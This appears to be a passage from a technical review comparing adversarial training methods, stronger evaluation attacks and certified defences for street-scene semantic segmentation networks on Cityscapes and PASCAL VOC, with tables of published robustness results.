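The same researchers trained every method in this comparison, which makes it fairer than one assembled from different papers. The table shows mIoU (%) on Cityscapes under 20-step PGD.

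| Training attack | PSPNet, 3 steps | PSPNet, 7 steps | DeepLabv3, 3 steps | DeepLabv3, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 14.13 | 20.70 | 19.19 | 21.92 |
| SegPGD | 15.90 | 15.98 | 16.63 | 20.01 |
| CosPGD | 15.72 | 20.81 | 17.28 | 23.42 |
| RP-PGD | 15.93 | 20.87 | 19.46 | 24.62 |
| EroSeg | 16.42 | 21.39 | 20.99 | 25.41 |

Using seven steps instead of three added 4.3 points on average across the five attacks, while using EroSeg instead of PGD added 2.1. SegPGD training did worse than plain PGD training in three of the four columns, so the advantage Gu and colleagues reported for SegPGD was not reproduced in this set-up.

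EroSeg's benefit was larger on clean images. After seven-step training, PSPNet scored 51.58% with EroSeg and 49.58% with PGD, and DeepLabv3 scored 50.94% and 46.69%. However, Song and colleagues' undefended networks reached only 59–60% clean mIoU, compared with about 74% in the earlier studies, so a better-trained network might respond differently.

The training attacks may also have been very small. Song and colleagues set a parameter α to 0.001 without defining it, and in this literature α normally means the step size. If it does here, three steps can move a colour value by at most 0.003 from its starting point, a tenth of the permitted radius. They tested with attacks of at most 20 steps, and Gu and colleagues found that much of a model's robustness can disappear between 20 and 100 steps.

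### Starting from a robust classifier

Segmentation networks normally start from a backbone trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Such a backbone has no resistance to attacks, so adversarial training has to make it robust and teach it segmentation at the same time. In a method called PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training), Croce and colleagues instead started from a backbone that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The decoder, which turns the backbone's features into a mask, begins with random weights.

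They trained at a radius of 4/255 and attacked every image using PGD with ordinary cross-entropy. Training with the losses from their own, stronger attacks brought no improvement. This is consistent with the Cityscapes studies, where the attack's design had little effect.

The table shows their results on PASCAL VOC for a UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional backbone. Accuracy is pixel accuracy, and the attack is SEA, their ensemble attack. The computation column gives the equivalent number of normal training epochs, calculated as the number of epochs times k + 1.

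| Backbone | Steps | Epochs | Computation | Clean mIoU (%) | Accuracy at 4/255 (%) | mIoU at 4/255 (%) | mIoU at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 86.5 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 86.7 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 88.6 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
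| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 88.6 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two steps and 50 epochs, training from an ordinary backbone gave almost no robustness, while training from a different backbone reached 86.7% accuracy. The ordinary backbone needed either 300 epochs or five steps to match that accuracy.

Croce and colleagues say that robust initialisation cuts training time by a factor of up to six, which holds when the alternative is a 300-epoch run. But a developer with an ordinary backbone could match the two-step result at 4/255 by training with five steps for 50 epochs, which takes only twice the computation and gives a higher mIoU at 8/255. The six-fold saving is more convincing for the strongest networks in the table, where 50 epochs from a robust backbone matched 300 epochs from an ordinary one, both with five steps.

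Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy only slightly in these runs. With normal training, this network reached a clean mIoU of 77.2%. The five-step network with a robust backbone scored two points lower, and adversarial training from the ordinary backbone for the same 50 epochs scored about four points lower.

Two-step training for 50 epochs fails from an ordinary backbone, although the same recipe produces robust classifiers on ImageNet. The reason is unclear, but too few weight updates may be part of it. Croce and colleagues' PASCAL VOC set has 8,498 training images, so 50 epochs in batches of 128 give only about 3,300 updates, compared with about 20,000 in 300 epochs. But on ADE20K, which has roughly 20,000 training images, two-step training still failed after 128 epochs, or about 20,000 updates, so a harder dataset evidently needs more.

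These are the ADE20K results for the same network:

| Backbone | Steps | Epochs | Computation | Clean mIoU (%) | Accuracy at 4/255 (%) | mIoU at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 384 | 36.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 128 | 384 | 34.7 | 45.9 | 15.1 |
| Robust | 5 | 32 | 192 | 25.2 | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 768 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 12.8 |
| Robust | 5 | 128 | 768 | 31.7 | 55.5 | 17.2 |

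The network trained from a robust backbone needed only a quarter of the epochs to beat the one trained from an ordinary backbone under attack, although its clean mIoU was 0.9 points lower. Training it for all 128 epochs raised clean mIoU by 6.5 points and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. Robustness reduced performance on clean images more than it did on PASCAL VOC. The best robust network scored 4.7 points lower on clean images than the two-step network, which had no useful robustness. Segmenter, a transformer network, also benefited from a robust backbone. Its accuracy at 4/255 was 55.5% after 32 epochs from a robust backbone, compared with 49.0% after 128 epochs from an ordinary one.

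The backbone also affects robustness. Croce and colleagues applied PIR-AT to a PSPNet with ResNet-50, the older backbone used in most of the Cityscapes studies. With five steps on PASCAL VOC, it reached 47.7% mIoU at 4/255. The UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T reached 59.0% even without robust initialisation. Some of the progress since DDC-AT therefore comes from better networks.

### Who pays for the robust classifier?

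The six-fold saving does not count the training of the robust classifier, because Croce and colleagues downloaded one that was already trained. Two-step training for 50 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes about 190 million image passes, counting one forward and one backward computation as a pass. Five-step training for 50 epochs on PASCAL VOC takes 2.5 million. The difference in computation is much smaller than these counts suggest, because the ImageNet images are only 224 pixels wide and a classifier has no decoder. Still, training the classifier is a large job for a developer who wants only one segmentation network.

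The compute needed to train a robust classifier is easier to justify when many developers share the result. Croce and colleagues used the same robust ConvNeXt-T for both datasets, and public collections such as RobustBench offer other robust classifiers. Classifiers trained with less compute also seem good enough. ConvNeXt-S, a slightly larger backbone, gave about the same robustness on PASCAL VOC after only 50 epochs of two-step ImageNet training as a ConvNeXt-T did after 300.

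Relying on downloaded robust classifiers limits the choice of network. Segmenter normally starts from classifiers trained on 384 × 384 images, but Croce and colleagues had to use ones trained at 224 × 224 because no robust model existed at the higher resolution. A manufacturer with its own compact in-car backbone would also have no robust model to download, and might have to pay for the ImageNet training.

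### No robust initialisation on driving data

None of these PIR-AT results come from driving data. There appear to be no published results for robust initialisation on Cityscapes or on BDD100K, a larger set of US driving scenes. In May 2026, Matyasko and colleagues still used DDC-AT as their strongest robust network for Cityscapes, and took their robust networks for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K from Croce and colleagues.

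The method could well help on street scenes, because Cityscapes has only about a third as many finely labelled training images as the PASCAL VOC set, which leaves less data for making an ordinary backbone robust. But Cityscapes images show wide scenes with small, distant objects, while the available classifiers learned from small pictures that mostly show one main subject, so their robustness may transfer less well. Only an experiment on driving data can show which difference matters more.

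Such an experiment would also need to change one variable at a time. Compared with the Cityscapes studies, Croce and colleagues changed the backbone, the adversarial share, the training radius and the number of steps. Halmosi and Jelasity isolated the adversarial share by training a Cityscapes PSPNet with three-step PGD on attacked images only.

### Training time in hours

Published GPU hours for multi-step training on Cityscapes are equally hard to find. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) describes training DeepLabv3 on FGSM, PGD and other attacks for 80,000 updates on one A100, a data-centre GPU, but gives no training time. Memory limited the batch to two full-size Cityscapes images.

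*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) reports that normal training took about 1.5 hours per run for a small network, HRNetV2-W16, on half-size Cityscapes images and 80% of the training set. If half the images were attacked, the k + 1 rule implies that three-step training would take 3.75 hours and seven-step training 6.75 hours. Attacking every image with seven steps would take 12 hours. A large network on full-size images would take far longer.

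The true times could be lower. At the increase Wiens and Hammer measured on Cityscapes, the 1.5-hour run would take only 2.2 hours with three-step training. The rule can overstate the increase for classifiers too. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 took 19.25 seconds per epoch with normal training and 123.85 seconds with 20-step PGD, which is 6.4 times as long rather than the 21 times expected from the rule. In the same study, leaving out the attacks in the first 10 to 30 of 100 epochs shortened training by a further 8–25%.

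## How much of the reported robustness survives stronger attacks?

Street-scene networks trained on half clean and half attacked images lose almost all their robustness at 8/255 under strong enough attacks. Most Cityscapes results on adversarial training come from networks trained this way. Networks trained only on attacked images keep about 16–20% mIoU on Cityscapes under such attacks, but their clean mIoU is about half that of an ordinary network.

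### Attacking the features inside the network

PGD raises the loss at the network's output. Halmosi and Jelasity moved the attack one stage earlier, to the features that the backbone passes to the last layers. Their attack, CIRA (cosine internal representation attack), draws a random vector z and changes the image so that the features point in the same direction as z:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of cos( f_b(x + δ), z )

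Here f_b is the backbone. CIRA needs no labels, because any large change of direction removes information that the last layers use. A stronger version, CIRA+, weights this objective and ordinary cross-entropy equally. Both replace PGD's fixed steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each colour value.

The table shows the mIoU (%) of PSPNets on Cityscapes at a radius of 0.03. Both PGD-trained networks used three attack steps, and the percentage beside each is the share of its training examples that were adversarial. The last column uses the most damaging attack for each image.

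| Training | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| DDC-AT (50%) | 71.70 | 28.70 | 14.28 | 10.89 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| PGD, 50% | 69.00 | 25.80 | 14.66 | 14.38 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PGD, 100% | 42.47 | 19.01 | 11.32 | 35.09 | 13.79 | 10.13 |

Under 120-step PGD, the half-adversarial network appears more robust than the network trained only on attacked images. Under CIRA+, it is less robust, scoring 0.72%, hardly more than the undefended network. Running PGD for more steps would probably not have revealed this.

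### Ten attacks on every image

A year later, Halmosi and colleagues tested 22 robust models on Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. They ran ten attacks on every image at a radius of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. Four of the attacks came from an early version of SEA, and two used Adam, one with cross-entropy and one with a cosine loss. The other four search for the smallest perturbation that fools nearly all pixels, and the team clipped those perturbations to that radius.

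These are the Cityscapes results for PSPNet. Those for DeepLabv3 are almost the same.

| Training | Adversarial share | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean mIoU (%) | Robust mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 93.09 | 0.00 | 66.28 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | 50% | 92.80 | 0.01 | 63.90 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 50% | 92.52 | 0.03 | 61.85 | 0.04 |
| SegPGD | 50% | 91.77 | 0.01 | 59.71 | 0.01 |
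| PGD | 100% | 83.83 | 51.45 | 32.74 | 16.37 |
| SegPGD | 100% | 83.32 | 69.84 | 31.19 | 20.29 |

All 12 half-adversarial models, across both datasets, scored below 0.1% mIoU under attack. Their clean scores are lower than in the original papers because Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues average predictions over overlapping tiles and, for clean images, over mirrored copies. Halmosi and colleagues instead attacked whole images at half size, but they reproduced the published values when they used the original procedure.

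Gu and colleagues never released their weights, so Halmosi and colleagues trained the SegPGD models themselves with the same settings as their PGD models, which implies three attack steps. Apparently nobody has tested the seven-step half-adversarial networks, which kept about 23% mIoU under 100-step PGD, against the stronger attacks. It would be surprising if four extra steps in training were enough for them to withstand those attacks.

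The study also compared only two shares of adversarial images, so attacking 75% or 90% of the images might keep some of the robustness with smaller drawbacks. Attacking every image doesn't guarantee robustness, since Croce and colleagues' two-step training failed when it started from an ordinary backbone.

### The price on clean images

DDC-AT lowers clean mIoU by 2.4 points in this table, and half-adversarial SegPGD training lowers it by 6.6. At 8/255, these losses brought almost no robustness, although earlier papers had presented them as a modest sacrifice for it. The networks that do resist the ten attacks lost 34–35 points, more than half of their clean mIoU.

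Pixel accuracy falls by only about ten points, so it doesn't reflect most of this loss. A mIoU of 31.19% is about what a network would score if it segmented six of the 19 classes perfectly and missed the other 13. The published results give no breakdown by class, but high pixel accuracy with low mIoU usually means that a network labels road, buildings and vegetation well and everything smaller badly. These errors would affect a vehicle on every drive, even without an attack.

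Other training methods seem to reduce clean accuracy less. Halmosi and Jelasity also trained a PSPNet entirely on three-step CIRA+ attacks. Its clean mIoU was 54.88%, about 12 points higher than that of the network trained entirely on PGD, and its worst-attack score was only half a point lower, at 9.60%. This network was not among the 22 in the later study, so its robustness against all ten attacks is unknown.

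On PASCAL VOC, the loss in clean-image performance that comes with adversarial training varies widely. The PSPNet that Halmosi and colleagues trained entirely on SegPGD attacks scored 23.27% on clean images and 5.88% under attack. Croce and colleagues also attacked every training image, but they started from a robust backbone and used five steps at half the radius. Their PSPNet scored higher on both counts, with 68.9% on clean images and 11.2% under SEA at 8/255. The two teams cropped the images differently and used different attacks, but those differences are far too small to explain a 45-point gap on clean images. The 35-point loss on Cityscapes therefore reflects one training recipe and may not be the smallest loss that robustness on street scenes requires.

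### Large regions and small objects

The best models Halmosi and colleagues tested were two of the UPerNets that Croce and colleagues had trained from robust backbones. The smaller one kept 32.79% mIoU on PASCAL VOC under all ten attacks, and its clean score was 0.4 points below that of a normally trained UPerNet. To check this result, Halmosi and colleagues changed how they averaged the scores.

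Instead of pooling the pixels of all images, image-averaged mIoU computes the ratio for each class in each image first:

NmIoU = (1/NC) Σₙ Σ_c TP_cn / (TP_cn + FP_cn + FN_cn)

N is the number of images, C is the number of classes, and the subscripts restrict each count to class c in image n. Suppose one photograph shows a bird covering 50,000 pixels and another shows a bird covering 500. Under attack, the network correctly labels 40,000 pixels of the large bird and none of the small one, with no false positives. The pooled IoU for birds is 40,000/50,500, or 79%, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 40%.

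| Model on PASCAL VOC | Pooled mIoU, clean (%) | Pooled mIoU, attacked (%) | Image-averaged, clean (%) | Image-averaged, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, robust backbone | 72.09 | 32.79 | 74.07 | 13.20 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD at 100% | 23.27 | 5.88 | 36.10 | 13.31 |

Under attack, the UPerNet's pooled score is more than five times the PSPNet's, but their image-averaged scores are equal. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the UPerNet is robust on the largest objects at the expense of small ones, a pattern they call size bias. Their example masks fit this explanation, since the attacks delete small birds completely but leave much of a large bird in place.

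The PSPNet has a cruder form of the same problem. Its robust pixel accuracy on PASCAL VOC was 46%, but most of the pixels it still classified correctly under attack were background. When Halmosi and colleagues counted only the pixels that belong to objects, its robust accuracy was 9%.

Size bias is plausible, but the study's supplement suggests that the image-averaged scores exaggerate it. Under the weakest of the ten attacks, the UPerNet kept 92.4% pixel accuracy and 69.1% pooled mIoU, both within about three points of its clean scores, but its image-averaged mIoU fell from 74.1% to 20.0%. Background fills about three quarters of the pixels, so background IoU should still be near 90% at that accuracy. An image containing background and one object would average about 45% even if the network missed the object entirely. A score of 20% is hard to explain unless the average also includes classes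 that appear in the attacked mask only as a few stray pixels, with each such class scoring zero. The printed formula does not specify how absent classes are counted.

### What is known about pedestrians and signs

On Cityscapes, the gap between the two scores is reversed. The PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD attacks had a robust image-averaged mIoU of 22.67%, slightly above its pooled mIoU of 20.29%. The Cityscapes tests included no model trained from a robust backbone, so the gap that Halmosi and colleagues interpret as size bias has appeared only on PASCAL VOC.

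Image-averaged mIoU favours classes that appear in every image, so a higher image-averaged score doesn't mean that small objects in street scenes are still segmented correctly under attack. Suppose a street image contains 12 of the 19 classes, and the attacked network scores 60% on road, building, vegetation and sky but zero on everything else, including pedestrians and signs. The image average is 4 × 60/12, or 20%. If every image gives this result and the other seven classes also score zero where they appear, the pooled score is only 4 × 60/19, or 12.6%.

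The remaining evidence for such losses is indirect. Under attack, the SegPGD-trained PSPNet keeps 84% of its clean pixel accuracy but only 65% of its clean mIoU, so the attack disproportionately harms classes with few pixels. Averaging the training loss over pixels also encourages this, because a distant pedestrian of 100 pixels makes up about 0.005% of a full Cityscapes image, and improving robustness on the road can reduce the average loss much more.

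A robust mIoU of 20% gives little indication of whether a car would still detect someone crossing ahead, even though that pedestrian may be the most important object in the image for the planner. It would be more useful to measure how many pedestrians and signs of each size the network still finds under a strong attack. No such figures appear to exist for robust Cityscapes networks.

### How small a perturbation is enough?

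Half-adversarial networks fail under attacks well below the usual radius. On PASCAL VOC, Croce and colleagues attacked the DDC-AT PSPNet at 2/255, a quarter of the radius used in its training. SEA reduced its mIoU from 76.0% to 0.1%. Even the weaker attacks, SegPGD and CosPGD, left only 2.2% and 3.9% after 300 steps each.

The best evidence for street scenes comes from Matyasko and colleagues, who in 2026 ran TsallisPGD and five other attacks on a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT on Cityscapes.

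| Radius | Normal PSPNet, TsallisPGD, mIoU (%) | DDC-AT, TsallisPGD, mIoU (%) | DDC-AT, lowest of the six attacks, mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 68.6 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| 0.25/255 | 5.6 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 13.9 |
| 1/255 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

DDC-AT made the network more robust. Under perturbations of a quarter of one 8-bit colour step, the DDC-AT network keeps half its clean mIoU, while the normally trained network keeps less than a tenth. But the benefit almost disappears at one full colour step, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

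Halmosi and colleagues found nearly the same limits with attacks that search for the smallest sufficient perturbation. Normal networks withstood perturbations up to about 0.25/255 and half-adversarial ones up to about 0.5/255. Some of the other models stayed somewhat robust up to about 16/255.

### Do misleading gradients explain the failure?

Halmosi and Jelasity suggest that half-adversarial training causes gradient obfuscation, which makes PGD miss damaging perturbations. They list this among their findings at the start of the paper, but later call it a speculative hypothesis that needs further study.

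They had two reasons to suspect this. First, 120-step PGD did less damage to the half-adversarial network than to the fully adversarial one, although CIRA+ showed the half-adversarial network to be far weaker. Second, ALMAProx, an attack with no limit on perturbation size, was run with the target of fooling 99% of the pixels in each image. It missed that target on many images against the half-adversarial networks, but always reached it eventually against the fully adversarial ones. Without a size limit, a solution exists for every image, so the attack must have failed to find it.

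Later results strengthen the case that PGD was failing. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a network's true robust mIoU cannot be higher at the larger radius. DDC-AT scored 14.28% under 120-step PGD at about 8/255, but Matyasko and colleagues reduced its mIoU to 6.4% at 1/255 using the same cross-entropy loss and a better search. The two teams prepared the images differently, so the comparison is approximate, but PGD had evidently missed damaging perturbations much closer to the original image.

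In tests by Halmosi and colleagues, an attack using ordinary cross-entropy gradients, Adam and 200 steps reduced a DDC-AT DeepLabv3 from 49.63% to 1.09% image-averaged mIoU, so the model's gradients were still useful to an attacker. DAG, another gradient attack, left the model at 45.29% with a step size of 0.001 and 20.80% with 0.003. The smaller step size reduced the undefended network to 5.48%. Half-adversarial training may distort the loss close to the clean image, so that short steps stall there and longer ones escape.

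One result from the 2023 study fits this reading poorly. A 120-step attack that optimised cross-entropy with Adam still left a DDC-AT PSPNet with 12.96% mIoU. The later attack used more steps, a slightly different form of Adam and whole images instead of separate blocks, and no experiment shows which change made it so much stronger.

Running a gradient-free attack on the same networks at the same radius would directly test whether obfuscated gradients made PGD fail. If the attack did more damage than PGD, misleading gradients would be the likely reason. Croce and colleagues left the design of such an attack to future work. Until someone runs this test, obfuscation remains a reasonable explanation for PGD's failure. The finding that half-adversarial networks are not robust at 8/255 doesn't depend on this explanation, because a successful attack proves a network vulnerable regardless of why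 other attacks failed.

### An attacker who sees only the labels

Adversarial training did better against a much less informed attacker in *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, August 2026), which came from a different team than EroSeg. This attacker can submit images to the network and see the resulting masks, but has no access to weights, gradients or probabilities. The attack is sparse, meaning it changes few pixels but may change each of them completely.

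SegPAR divides the image into the regions that the network assigned to each class. Within each region, a small learning program chooses pixels and sets each of their colour channels to its minimum or maximum value. After each query, the program's reward is the number of pixels that newly lost their original label minus the number that returned to it. The attack keeps the best changes and adds more, up to 1,000 queries and roughly 5% of the pixels.

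| Network | Training | Cityscapes, clean (%) | Cityscapes, attacked (%) | VOC, clean (%) | VOC, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Normal | 79.3 | 5.7 | 86.0 | 24.0 |
| PSPNet | DDC-AT | 71.4 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 38.2 |
| DeepLabv3 | Normal | 79.8 | 10.1 | 86.1 | 23.8 |
| DeepLabv3 | DDC-AT | 71.0 | 42.8 | 82.8 | 29.7 |

Under SegPAR on Cityscapes, the DDC-AT networks kept well over half their clean mIoU, while the normal networks kept 7–13%. SegPAR does not use the network's gradients, so misleading gradients cannot explain this advantage. But the comparison covers only 100 images per dataset, and the normal networks came from a public model library. Their clean scores show that they differ from the DDC-AT networks in more than the use of attacked images.

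Song and colleagues describe the gains on PASCAL VOC as marginal and conjecture that adversarial training helps more at high resolution, where a sparse attack has more pixels to search. But the undefended networks' performance fell further on Cityscapes than on PASCAL VOC, so high resolution alone did not protect them.

On an undefended DeepLabv3 for Cityscapes, SegPAR also sharply reduced the IoU of small objects (traffic signs, traffic lights, persons and riders) within about 200 queries. An earlier sparse attack that treated the image as a whole took much longer. This suggests that an attacker who spreads the effort over all classes can quickly degrade the segmentation of small objects, even without access to the network's internals.

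The results for the DDC-AT PSPNet on Cityscapes look contradictory until one compares what each attacker could do:

| Attack | What the attacker may use | Clean mIoU (%) | Attacked mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegPAR | Predicted labels, 1,000 queries, about 4% of pixels | 71.4 | 40.5 |
| PGD, 6 steps (Xu and colleagues) | Gradients, 0.03 | 71.7 | 28.7 |
| PGD, 100 steps (Gu and colleagues) | Gradients, 0.03 | 71.86 | 12.97 |
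| TsallisPGD, 300 steps | Gradients, 1/255 | 64.7 | 2.1 |
| CIRA+, 120 steps | Gradients and internal features, 0.03 | 71.70 | 0.53 |
| Ten attacks | Gradients, 8/255 | 63.90 | 0.01 |

DDC-AT makes damaging perturbations harder to find without removing them. This is enough to hold off an attacker with little information or a short search, but a well-equipped attacker still finds them. SegPAR is hard to rank by strength against the other attacks because it may change a pixel by far more than 8/255. A sparse attack with full access to the gradients would show how much of the 40.5% comes from real resistance and how much from the 1,000-query limit, but Song and colleagues report no such attack on the DDC-AT networks.

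### The consequence for single-step training

Wiens and Hammer base their case for single-step training on a comparison with a baseline trained with three-step attacks on half of its examples. Halmosi and colleagues' attacks reduced mIoU to 0.04% on a PGD-trained network with the same architecture, adversarial share, number of steps and radius as that baseline.

Fast Newton was also trained on half-attacked data and did about as well as that baseline under ten-step attacks. Wiens and Hammer's two networks would therefore probably lose nearly all their mIoU under the ten attacks. This is an inference, since none of the 22 models used single-step training and nobody appears to have retested the two networks. They also differ from the tested network in some details, such as a newer version of the ResNet-50 backbone.

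If the inference is right, single-step and multi-step training may have matched each other in a setting where neither provides much protection at 8/255. That would not make single-step training the worse method. A fair comparison would attack every training image and test the networks with an ensemble of attacks. By the k + 1 rule, single-step training would then take half the computation of three-step training, a larger reduction than the 40% predicted when half the images are attacked. But attacking every image would also remove the clean images from training, and no published experiment shows whether a single-step street-scene network would stay stable without them.

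## What defences exist besides adversarial training?

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. A network can withstand every attack its developers try and still fail against another, as the half-adversarial Cityscapes networks did. Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee, but so far only against perturbations far smaller than the usual 8/255. The other alternatives give no guarantee, and researchers have tested several of them only with attacks that were not designed to counter the defence.

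| Defence | Guarantee | Extra work in training | Extra work per frame in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Small ℓ2 radius, with high confidence | Training on noisy images | Usually 60 or more forward passes |
| Lipschitz network | Small ℓ2 radius, with certainty | 1.1 to 2.4 times normal training time on small images | Almost none |
| Input cleaning | None | A filter or a second network | Running the filter or network |
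| Multi-task training | None | A second task | None, if the second output is removed |
| Several networks, consistency checks | None | Several networks or tasks | Running all of them |
| Data with robust features only | None | Adversarial training, then building the dataset | None |

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the network's single prediction with a vote. The system adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and gives each pixel the class that wins most often. A small perturbation changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a class wins with a probability above τ, it remains the winner for every perturbation with

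‖δ‖₂ < R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 0.674, or 0.17.

Image classification needs one such vote, but a full Cityscapes image needs two million. A single unstable pixel would ruin a certificate for the whole mask, and two million statistical tests would produce many false positives. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solved both problems with an algorithm called SegCertify:

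1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies and note each pixel's most frequent class.
2. Run it on 100 new copies and count how often that class wins at each pixel. Reusing the first 10 would bias the test.
3. For each pixel, calculate how likely such a count would be if the true probability were only τ.
4. Apply the Holm correction, which tightens the tests so that the chance of even one false certificate in the image stays below 0.1%.
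5. Output the class for every pixel that passes, and abstain on the others.

For two million pixels, the correction lowers the error probability allowed in the strictest test to about 5 in 10 billion. At τ = 0.75, a pixel passes that test only if about 97 or 98 of the 100 copies agree. At τ = 0.95, 100 copies are too few even if they all agree, and a pixel needs about 420 in full agreement to pass. Fischer and colleagues used 500 for that setting.

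These are some of their Cityscapes results, averaged over 100 images. Abstentions count against pixel accuracy.

| Setting | Certified ℓ2 radius | Pixel accuracy (%) | mIoU (%) | Abstentions (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network, no certificate | none | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
| σ = 0.25, 100 copies | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
| σ = 0.5, 100 copies | 0.34 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 92 |
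| σ = 0.5, 500 copies, image shrunk to a quarter of its width and height | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |

Shrinking the image averages out some of the noise, which is why the last row is better than the one above it despite its larger radius.

The certificate covers the vote, not the underlying network, so a manufacturer cannot certify a network in the laboratory and then run it once per frame on the road. The vehicle would have to repeat the vote for every frame, which at 30 frames per second takes 3,300 forward passes per second.

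Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that SegCertify abstained more often at object boundaries in Cityscapes (19.3% of pixels) than elsewhere (5.1%). Their method, AdaptiveCertify, can certify a coarser class when the network's predictions are split between related ones. If the network labels a pixel "car" in 60 noisy copies of an image and "truck" in 40, SegCertify abstains, while AdaptiveCertify can certify "vehicle". This reduced abstentions at boundaries to 13.7%. The coarser label can still be useful because a planner may not need the exact class of an object that is in the way.

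### Certificates from one forward pass

In December 2025, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues introduced a much faster method in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. They constrain every layer of the network so that the output scores can never change by more than L times the change in the image, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and both changes are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

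For each correctly labelled pixel, the smallest image change that could alter the label is at least

r = m / (√2 · L)

where m is the gap between the pixel's two highest scores. An attacker who wants to change several pixels must pay for all of them from one budget, because the squares of their r values cannot add up to more than ε². Here ε is the attack's ℓ2 radius.

Suppose five correct pixels have r values of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.20, and ε is 0.1, which gives a budget of ε² = 0.01. The squares of the three smallest r values add up to 0.0083, and adding the fourth, 0.0144, would exceed the budget. At most three pixels can therefore change, so the certified accuracy is 40%. Sorting the pixels of a real image by r and adding up the squares takes almost no time compared with the forward pass.

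Massena and colleagues compared this with SegCertify on Cityscapes at 1024 × 1024 pixels, using an A100 GPU. They also counted abstentions as errors.

| Method | ℓ2 radius | Forward passes | Certified pixel accuracy (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 0.10 | 1 | 81.80 | about 0.1 |
| SegCertify | 0.10 | 60 | 53.48 | 59.8 |
| SegCertify | 0.10 | 80 | 83.13 | 62.1 |
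| Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 1 | 77.34 | about 0.1 |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 60 | 38.91 | 60.3 |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 120 | 84.84 | 63.3 |

They describe their method as about 600 times faster, but much of that gap probably comes from SegCertify's slow statistics code. Going from 60 passes to 120 added only three seconds, so 120 passes should take about six seconds, and the per-pixel tests should account for most of the rest. Each test result depends only on how many copies agree, so a table of 121 precomputed values could replace millions of calculations. Their method would then be closer to 60 times faster, though SegCertify would still be far too slow for driving.

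The Lipschitz constraint lowers accuracy on clean images. A constrained DeepLabv3 trained for accuracy scored 51.80% mIoU on Cityscapes, while the same design without constraints scored 64.55%. The constrained network was also too fragile to certify at useful radii, so Massena and colleagues had to train a second, less accurate one with a loss that favours larger margins. Their method also does not work with standard transformers, whose attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

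Here too, certified pixel accuracy can stay high while the guarantee for pedestrians almost disappears. The guaranteed IoU for the class "person" was 47.37% without an attack, 31.76% at a radius of 0.01 and 3.83% at 0.1, where certified pixel accuracy was still 81.80%. These are worst-case bounds, and an actual attack might not reach them. On a dataset of pet photographs, accuracy under the strongest of three attacks stayed above the certified value, and the gap widened as the radius grew.

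### An ℓ2 certificate says little about ℓ∞ attacks

A certified radius of 0.17 sounds larger than the usual attack radius of 8/255, or 0.03, but the two numbers measure different things. The ℓ∞ radius limits each colour value separately, while the ℓ2 radius limits all the changes together. For an image with d colour values,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A full Cityscapes image has 6.3 million values, so √d is about 2,508. An FGSM perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 79, more than 460 times the certified radius of 0.17.

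Conversely, that certificate covers an equal change to every colour value in the image only if the change is smaller than 0.17/2,508, or about one fifty-eighth of an 8-bit colour step. Within the same radius, an attacker could change only 29 colour values by 8/255. A perturbation of a quarter of a colour step, which is enough to defeat an undefended PSPNet, can have an ℓ2 length of 2.5 on a full-size image, about 14 times the certified radius.

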